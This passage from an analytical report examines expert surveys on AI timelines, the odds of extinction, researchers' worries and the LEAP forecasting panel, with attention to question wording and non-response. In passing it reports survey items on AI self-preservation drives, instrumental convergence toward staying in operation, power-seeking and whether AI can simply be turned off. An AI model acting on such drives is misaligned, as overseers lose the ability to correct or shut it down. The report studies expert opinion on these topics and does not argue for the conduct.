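| 40 | nearly 100% | 50% | 24% | 58% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 82% | 50% | 77% |

The median of the three medians is 40 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% after about 26. For the average to be 50%, the three probabilities must add up to 150%. By then the respondent with the earliest forecast is nearly certain, at about 97%, so the other two need to add only 53 percentage points. None of the three puts the chance after 26 years close to 50%.

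Averaging also widens the forecast. The averaged curve reaches 10% after about two years and 90% after about 192, while the middle respondent's curve reaches them after six and 133. If the longest of the three medians rises from 100 years to 1,000, the median of the medians stays at 40, but the averaged curve reaches 50% after 38 years instead of 26. Extreme views therefore affect the averaged curve, but far less than they affect the mean of the three medians, which would jump from 48 years to 348.

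Adamczewski found that the mean curve is above the median curve at first and below it later for HLMI, FAOL and all four of the specific occupations in the survey. He prefers the median because it gives the same result whether it is taken over probabilities or over years, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. An argument for the mean is that it counts a small group of people who expect HLMI very soon, which seems right if they may know something, while an argument for the median is that it describes the person in the middle.

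### The dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023

This method gave the following years for a 50% chance.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 75 | 104 | 69 |

The HLMI date moved by one year in the six years before the 2022 survey and by 13 years in the fourteen months after it. Grace and colleagues tested the later change among people who had answered in the fixed-probabilities format and found it very unlikely to be due to chance. The change is better evidence than either date. The two answer formats gave dates 17 years apart in 2023, which is more than the 13-year shift, so a reader can't put much trust in 2047 itself. But both surveys used the same wording and mix of formats, so any bias they introduce should be similar in both. Even the format that gave the later date in 2023 implied a shorter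 wait than the two formats combined had in 2022.

Respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Like the 1972 poll, these results fit poorly with the idea that forecasters always place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead. Sarma and colleagues say the evidence for that idea is limited.

The FAOL date fell by 48 years and the HLMI date by 13, but respondents didn't necessarily change their minds more about FAOL. The averaged FAOL curve is very flat, so a small change in confidence moves the date a long way. When Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 data, the FAOL curve rose from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110 (the published date for 50% is 2116), while the HLMI curve rose from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047. If every respondent had become five percentage points more confident of both, the HLMI date would have moved by about three years and the FAOL date by a decade or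 more.

Charts of these results usually show a narrow band around the averaged curve. The band is a confidence interval for the average, though it is easy to mistake for the range of expert opinion. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because the sample was larger. Adamczewski shows that a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart. When asked about FAOL by 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%, so few gave an answer close to the average of around 50%.

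The surveys also asked what would happen after HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. In 2016 the figures were 10% and 50%.

*Forecasting AI Progress*, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of the same kind of people. The team wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 (about 20%) took part. The survey falls in the long gap between 2016 and 2022, but AI Impacts notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded or altered many of the questions. Their HLMI requires machines, taken together, to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and the remaining tasks could be the ones that people expect to take longest. Forecasts for HLMI and FAOL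 are decades apart in the main series, so a change of definition could matter a great deal.

### Forecasts for single tasks

AI Impacts also asked about narrower milestones, 39 of them in 2023. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year, even if no lab chose to. Each person answered for four randomly chosen tasks, which gave around 250 forecasts per task.

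For 33 of the 39 tasks, the combined forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of succeeding within ten years. These included folding laundry and writing a new song that listeners couldn't tell from one by a star such as Taylor Swift. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help by 2028. According to VentureBeat, the tasks they expected to take longest included wiring a new house (17 years), proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal (22 years) and solving a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (27 years). The forecasts were made in 2023, and AI managed some of the tasks much sooner than predicted.

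The task forecasts moved less than the HLMI date. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Part of the reason is that a task people expect in eight years can't come forward by thirteen. But the comparison with 2016 is harder to explain. Of the 18 tasks in the first survey, 15 had later dates in 2023, even though the date for HLMI, which includes all of them, had come forward by 14 years. Dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople had also moved later since 2016, and only the date for AI researchers had moved earlier. Researchers apparently don't estimate the date for HLMI by working out when AI will be able to do the hardest tasks.

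### Why two similar questions give dates 69 years apart

In all three surveys, respondents put FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI. The two should arrive at about the same time, because a job is made up of tasks, or can be seen as one large task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, or be close to it.

The definition of HLMI that respondents read covered "every task". The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar and points out that it includes physical as well as intellectual work. Some accounts of the survey make the gap look less strange than it is by using a weaker definition. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A long gap would be reasonable under that definition, because the last few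 professions might take decades longer to automate.

The gap appears in the raw answers, so the curve fitting doesn't explain it either. The typical respondent asked about HLMI gave it a 50% chance within 40 years, while the typical respondent asked about FAOL gave it a 10% chance within 50 years. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to a difference between the two groups.

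Grace and colleagues say that they don't know the cause. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in the answers produced by wording alone. But the researchers also point to two other differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who fears a great war or an economic collapse would have reason to give a later date for FAOL.

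This can explain only a small part of the gap. In 2051 the averaged curve for HLMI is above 50% and the one for FAOL is at 20%. For disruption to explain the whole difference, respondents would have to see about a 60% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent full automation by mid-century, since that is what it would take to reduce 50% to 20%. That seems far too high a chance for a group of working AI researchers to expect.

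The groups also differed in what they were asked just before. The FAOL group first had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to go and give a date for it. The question about all jobs came after these. The HLMI group was not asked these earlier questions. People can more easily say that machines will do "every task" in twenty years when no particular task comes to mind than after spending a minute on the job that seems hardest to automate. This seems the most promising explanation, and a future survey could test it by giving some people the FAOL question first.

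Respondents may also have understood the two milestones differently and taken HLMI to mean something easier than its definition. Two other results from 2023 fit this. The combined forecast for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was 27 years, three years later than the one for HLMI, even though HLMI as defined would have to be able to do this too. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and different people answered the two questions. Respondents also gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions thirty years after HLMI, and the question counted vastly cheaper machines as vastly better. If machines already did everything better and more cheaply when HLMI arrived, a 40% chance that thirty more years would not make them vastly better or cheaper seems high. It makes more sense if respondents imagined HLMI as a machine with general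 intelligence that still had a lot of practical work to learn.

A third set of answers gives dates much closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL one. AI Impacts asked people how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it, and projected the same pace forward. Someone who had seen a third of the distance covered in ten years would have twenty years to go. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This method ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said the first. But the projections are for single areas, such as computer vision, which people could reasonably expect to reach human level long before machines can do every job. They give some support to the shorter forecast for HLMI but don't show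 that the FAOL date is wrong.

The gap also grows with the probability chosen. The year for a 10% chance was 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, ten years apart. The gap is 20 years at 20% and 69 years at 50%. At 80%, Adamczewski's rerun gives 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL. So the people who expect early automation give fairly similar dates for both, and much of the disagreement is about how likely full automation is to take centuries.

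Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. Using medians, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% figures rather than the 50% one, together with the spread of opinion. A quarter of the forecasts for 2048 were below 1%, and another quarter were above 60%.

A pooled forecast prevents people from choosing whichever date suits their argument, but it is only meaningful if both groups had the same event in mind. If the HLMI group was thinking of something easier, 2073 combines forecasts of two different events and doesn't predict when either will happen. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in pooling, and he concedes that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable because it changes so much with the wording. It would be safer to give both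 dates, each with its definition.

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Most readers who came across 2047 in this literature would not have learned that other researchers in the same survey, who were asked about jobs instead of tasks, had answered 2116.

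## Asking for the probability of extinction

The AI Impacts surveys are also the source of the widely quoted 5% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or something about as bad. Like the dates, this number depends on how the question is worded.

### Outcome, deadline and condition

People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for a "P(doom)", a personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for estimating its probability. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, considers it effectively zero. Different definitions of "doom" can't explain much of a gap that wide, but they matter when comparing estimates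 that are closer together.

A survey question should specify the outcome, the time frame and the assumptions. The 5% covers both extinction and similarly severe disempowerment, and in AI Impacts' FAQ Katja Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of it is for extinction alone. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. The survey therefore doesn't support a headline about a 5% chance of extinction.

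If the danger lasts a long time, the probability of extinction depends on the deadline in the question. A steady risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 7% by 2100 but 63% over a thousand years, so someone with that belief could give either figure. The answer also depends on what the question assumes. Leaving aside any danger from weaker AI, someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing should give twice as high a probability of extinction when the question assumes HLMI will exist as when it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gives separate catastrophe forecasts for fast and slow AI progress.

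Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, took AI Impacts' wording and added the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They surveyed people attending a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Respondents picked one of seven ranges instead of writing a number, and only one range was below 5%. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires was 40–60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. Most of that difference probably comes from who attended, but the survey can't separate that from other influences: the added assumption ruled out major government intervention, the median answer was also the middle option on the scale, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

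### What researchers answered in 2023

In the survey reported by Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts asked almost every respondent about catastrophe twice. It asked them to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also gave each person one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction or similar disempowerment.

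| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The medians are similar, but the last question got the highest answers of the three about extinction when it should have got the lowest. It asks only about losing control of AI, and AI advances could also cause extinction in other ways, such as people using AI to kill each other. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with means of 20.5% and 15.7%. The unpacking bias that Sandberg and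 Bostrom warned about may be responsible. Some people may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if we lost control of AI, and that probability should be higher.

The century deadline made little difference. The mean was 1.8 points lower with it, which could easily be chance. Perhaps most respondents had roughly a century in mind anyway, or thought that humanity would solve the problem by then or not at all.

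The question that asked respondents to assume HLMI will exist had the lowest mean answer, although that assumption should have raised the answers. The format may be the reason, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less for the worst one. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About one in ten gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance.

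Many of the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes were optimists. Someone who gives 30% to each of the two good outcomes, 20% to the neutral one and 10% to each of the two bad ones belongs to this group, but thinks a good result is three times as likely as a bad one. In the survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists, or about a third of the whole sample, gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to extremely good outcomes. Overall, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

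The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which makes opinion look more stable than it was. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Many people probably answer exactly 5% because it is a round number, and a median within such a cluster can stay the same while other answers change. It isn't clear that researchers had become less afraid, however, because the mean answer to the plain question about extinction rose slightly over the same period, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The median for "extremely good" outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later surveys.

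AI Impacts also asked about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI is dangerous because "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other AI problems. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Another question listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, a less than even chance. A prominent argument that AI could cause extinction depends on that trait.

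Fifty-five percent of respondents said that other people's fears were due to a large extent or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. For humanity's sake, 35% wanted slower AI progress over the next five years, 38% wanted faster progress and 27% wanted the current pace.

### Objections to the survey, and the replies

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, told Scientific American that he liked some of the questions but that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He especially objected to the instruction to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher expects, and argued that almost any answer under that assumption could support an alarming conclusion. Someone who considers HLMI impossible has no sensible way to answer such a question. But only one of the four questions in the table includes the assumption, and the other three have higher means, so the assumption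 can't be inflating the estimates.

Dietterich's broader complaint, that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea, is harder to answer. Respondents don't carry out a risk analysis or have to give reasons, and he would rather fund careful research on each risk. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it because the questions don't specify how extinction would happen or what the AI could do. Naming a mechanism probably wouldn't lower the numbers, since the question about loss of control comes closest to naming one and got the highest answers. A serious analysis of each step might lower them, but nobody can do that in a 15-minute survey.

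Grace replies in the FAQ that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates and defends asking for them on two grounds. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. Second, governments have to act on guesses about AI whether or not anyone states them. The first argument is stronger because it holds even if the 5% is inaccurate, as long as a substantial number of researchers sincerely report a risk.

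Another objection is that unconcerned researchers may not have opened the survey. A commenter raised it when Grace (2024) summarized the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, arguing that with a response rate of 15%, their absence could distort the answers. The FAQ has several replies. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people left when extinction came up. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many of them could have been AI safety researchers. The median answer was also 5% among people who had given the subject little or very little thought.

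These replies make it very unlikely that worried enthusiasts produced the result. But they don't show what the 85% who didn't respond think, and a modest difference in their views would move the median. On the question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance. If 48% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone would be below 5%. For the overall share to fall to one in ten, fewer than 2% of non-respondents could have given an answer that high. Non-response could therefore easily have shifted the median, but it is unlikely to account for the finding that a sizable minority of researchers see a serious risk. Grace lists non-response as a remaining weakness and suggests testing its effect by paying some people much more than $50.

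Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at those conferences might well rank present harms above extinction, so the choice of venues could affect the results, as it did in the early polls.

Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received money from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. She has also written a long set of arguments against the case that AI threatens human extinction. This is a fair defense against the charge of slanting results for money, but a weaker one against the milder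 charge that people who share their funders' interests tend to choose the same topics. Readers can allow for that because the questions are public.

### Percentages and odds

An experiment with the answer format poses the most serious challenge to the numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a public survey alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and skilled forecasters debated existential risks. The 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a post by the institute and Bridget Williams. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

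In a follow-up, the institute first showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the probability of extinction by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than the earlier answer of 5 percent (1 in 20). The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

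A new answer format wouldn't change anyone's considered view of human survival by that much, so most of these people probably had no number in mind and took one from the cues available. The format was one cue, since percentages are usually used for things like elections, where the chances are rarely tiny, and "1 in X" for things like lotteries. The examples were another. Both medians are close to the odds of a newborn becoming president, so some respondents may have decided that extinction was a little less likely than that. Because the format and the examples changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A further study could give some people the same examples expressed as percentages, and others the odds format with only common events as examples.

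It also can't show which answer is better. The second set isn't more credible just because it is less alarming, since it makes extinction by AI only a third as likely as a given baby becoming US president.

No AI researchers took part in the experiment, so it is unknown how far its results apply to them. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to their respondents, but expect expertise and quantitative training to reduce it. An employee of the institute guessed that it also mattered less for the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. But even a much weaker effect could be large. If changing the format divided researchers' answers by only a thousand, a median of 5% would become 1 in 20,000.

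Grace gives several reasons in the FAQ to think that researchers who say 5% mean it. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0 or 1, and many respondents gave answers well above 5%, which can't all be mistaken attempts to express tiny probabilities. This addresses rounding, but not the possibility that some people had no number in mind until the question suggested a range. Grace also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers, when their answers should be lower if thinking more about the subject showed 5% to be a mistake. That is better evidence, though people who are already worried are more likely to spend time thinking about AI risk. Grace knew of no replication in October 2025. A direct test would be to randomly assign AI researchers to answer in percentages or odds, as AI Impacts already does with its two formats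 for dates.

### What worries researchers most

The University College London team avoided probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as having special access to the future and hides how diverse and uncertain their views are. The team collected the names of people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online archive since 2020, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them in June and July 2024. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey, which gives the stated response rate of 7.6%. The team analyzed 4,260 completed replies, about 4% of those invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organizations and 81% were men. They came from 92 countries, but the survey was available only in English.

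The team sorted the 3,718 answers to the open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the loss of jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%, just behind inequality and the difficulty of explaining how AI systems reach their decisions. Another 1.4% said nothing worried them.

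The ranking depends on how finely one divides the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use into a group that covers nearly a quarter of the replies. One could also combine existential risk with alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). If no reply fell into more than one of these categories, the total would be 12%, more than any single category. Any overlap would lower that total, and some of those replies had nothing to do with catastrophe. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in an article for Responsible AI UK that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. She still concludes that such fears are a small part of the picture, which would be true even at 12%.

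Karanam's article presents the survey as evidence that AI researchers are not concerned about an existential threat. The open question can't show that, because it recorded only what worried people most. If a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and three of them named it as their greatest worry, both surveys' results would be correct. The other 97 might worry more about misinformation because it is already here, or about jobs because they expect to lose theirs. Nearly 90% of respondents didn't name malicious use either, but that doesn't mean they are indifferent to it. The result also can't support the 5% estimate, since researchers could have given the same answers if most of them put the risk at one in a million.

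The AI Impacts respondents, whose median probability of extinction was 5%, also put more familiar problems first. AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion with 79%. Catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern.

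The two findings are in some tension, however. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance that everyone dies amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who firmly believed in that chance and ranked worries by expected deaths would name extinction first. Few researchers did, which suggests that many aren't confident in such numbers, imagine something milder or more distant than the death of everyone, or don't rank their worries this way, but we can't tell which from their answers.

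Researchers were fairly positive about AI in the rest of the London survey. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54% thought that AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks, compared with 28% in a British survey of the public. The benefits researchers chose most often from a list were access to education (75%), easier work (72%), access to healthcare (57%) and help with household tasks (55%). Fewer than 1% expected AI to have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public.

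Researchers and the public were much closer in their views on harms. Both groups' top three concerns were disinformation (chosen by 77% of researchers), the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). Researchers' fourth choice was reduced social interaction (47%), while the public's was worse customer service. A large majority of researchers worried that AI's harms and benefits would be unequally distributed. Almost all, especially women, wanted regulators to consider the effects on different groups. Women were also twice as likely as men to name bias as their greatest worry (8% against 4%).

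The team also asked about the conduct of AI companies. Two-thirds of researchers held the people who create AI systems responsible for their effects. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, while 47% of academics and 43% of people in industry wanted companies to get explicit permission from creators. Most thought industry had too much influence over research priorities and wanted advanced models to be open source. They favored more public money for AI in healthcare and education, and were much less keen on military AI. On average, they were less insistent than the public that AI systems should be able to explain their decisions.

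In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% took neither side, though the survey neither defined AGI nor gave a date. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). But they were also keener on developing AI quickly. Overall, 29% of respondents wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, and about 40% did not. Respondents at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much. They were themselves more often worried about hype and jobs, and less often about the environment.

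Grace in turn criticizes the London survey for its low response rate, leaving out a fifth of the completed replies, and reporting no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. The later paper says the team dropped those replies because the respondents had not confirmed their consent, and it acknowledges that some self-selection is likely. Like the 2023 survey, the London survey is somewhat dated, because the team collected the answers before the first reasoning models came out.

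### Does unfamiliarity explain the disagreement?

Researchers with similar training may differ so much about the risk because some of them don't know the arguments. Severin Field tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey of 111 experts that found one camp seeing AI as a controllable tool and another as an uncontrollable agent. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. About two-thirds of those who replied were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety, so the results for safety researchers come from roughly ten people.

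The respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

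| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it, which must be at least 37%, since that many knew it a little or better. People can also know an idea without knowing its name, and 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. Also, 43% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in machine learning theory.

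Field based nine statements on objections that researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Respondents were split on several of them. Among all respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 42% that AGI is too far away to worry about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and 35% that "we can always just turn off our AIs". Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the statement about turning AI off, while academics averaged 2.9 and industry staff 2.7. Respondents agreed more with each other on two other statements. Only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time and slows important progress, and 57% thought that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. Views on AI welfare were only weakly related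 to which camp respondents belonged to.

People who knew the safety ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry could also be what leads people to learn the ideas, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers do so as part of their job.

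Field's survey also included an experiment that tested cause more directly. It randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article on AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, the first three texts should have raised concern more than the magazine article did. The test was weak, though, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people continued past it. Some respondents also rejected the arguments after reading them. One complained that they extrapolated naively from a graph, and another said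 they offered drama but no evidence.

Newcomers may be easier to persuade than experts. After the Harvard talk, the median estimate in the audience rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and people who have just heard an author speak may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. They suggest that the experts got more out of the counterarguments Kestin raised on stage, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing, but this is only a guess because just two experts changed their estimates.

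## A standing panel of experts: the LEAP forecasts

Kestin and Soares could see whose estimates had changed because they questioned the same people before and after the talk. AI Impacts recruits a largely new sample for each round, so when its forecast date for HLMI changes, part of the change could in principle come from who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP to follow the same people over time. It has surveyed them roughly every month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years, returning to earlier questions starting in the second year.

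Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions, and panelists explain their forecasts in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves, in which the experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words. The institute tries to ask only questions that can eventually be settled by rules fixed in advance, some within months and others after decades. In time, this should show whether the panelists who were right about the near future hold different views about the distant future than the other panelists.

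The precise rules of a forecasting question can exclude events that many readers would count. In wave 9, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

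### The panel and its comparison groups

By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute picked the computer scientists mainly from lists of highly cited authors and of top-rated conference papers, and the economists from similar lists and from conferences on the economics of AI. It found industry staff through their work on leading models or their jobs at well-funded companies, and policy researchers through the institutions they work for. Twenty of the industry panelists work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

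The institute's lists included 4,013 people, and 280 of them (7%) completed a survey. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and under 4% for people in industry. Invitees could also recommend colleagues, which led to another 172 invitations.

Murphy and colleagues could measure part of the resulting bias because they had information about the people they invited. People with ties to effective altruism were 14% of invitees but 28% of participants. Employees of the top AI labs were 18% of invitees but 8% of participants. The institute corrects for this by raking, a standard polling method that adjusts how much each answer counts until the sample matches the target group on several traits at once. After raking, people with ties to effective altruism made up 12% of the sample and lab employees 16%, and the headline results hardly changed.

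That is more reassuring about effective altruism than about the labs. Raking counts each participating lab employee about twice to stand in for colleagues who didn't take part. If those colleagues stayed away because they were busier or knew things they couldn't discuss, weighting can't recover their views.

The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4%. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

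LEAP also gives prizes for accuracy, based on a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when they report what they really believe. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by answering 70%, 0.25 by answering 50% and 0.30 by answering 100%. This incentive is weakest for the longest forecasts, because few panelists will be alive to receive a prize for a forecast about 2100.

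Two other groups answer the same questions. One is 60 superforecasters, most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey. The other is about 1,400 members of the American public, weighted to match the national population. Most of them had already taken part in demanding studies for the institute, so they are probably more attentive than respondents to an ordinary opinion poll.

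The four kinds of experts gave similar forecasts, and the small differences between them were rarely statistically significant. The groups were so small that the survey could only have detected fairly large differences, but the results still contrast with Müller and Bostrom's poll, where the choice of group could more than double the estimated risk. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public expected considerably less. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%. The leaders of the big AI companies expected faster progress than any of these groups.

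The panelists disagree a lot, and if their fields don't explain it, people in the same field must disagree with each other. For many questions, panelists give a median, a lower value that they think has a 25% chance of being too high, and a higher value that they think has a 25% chance of being too low. This lets Murphy and colleagues split the total variance of the forecasts into uncertainty within each person's forecast, which is the average of the individual variances, and disagreement between people, which is the variance of the individual means. If one expert expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, both parts are 100 and each accounts for half of the total.

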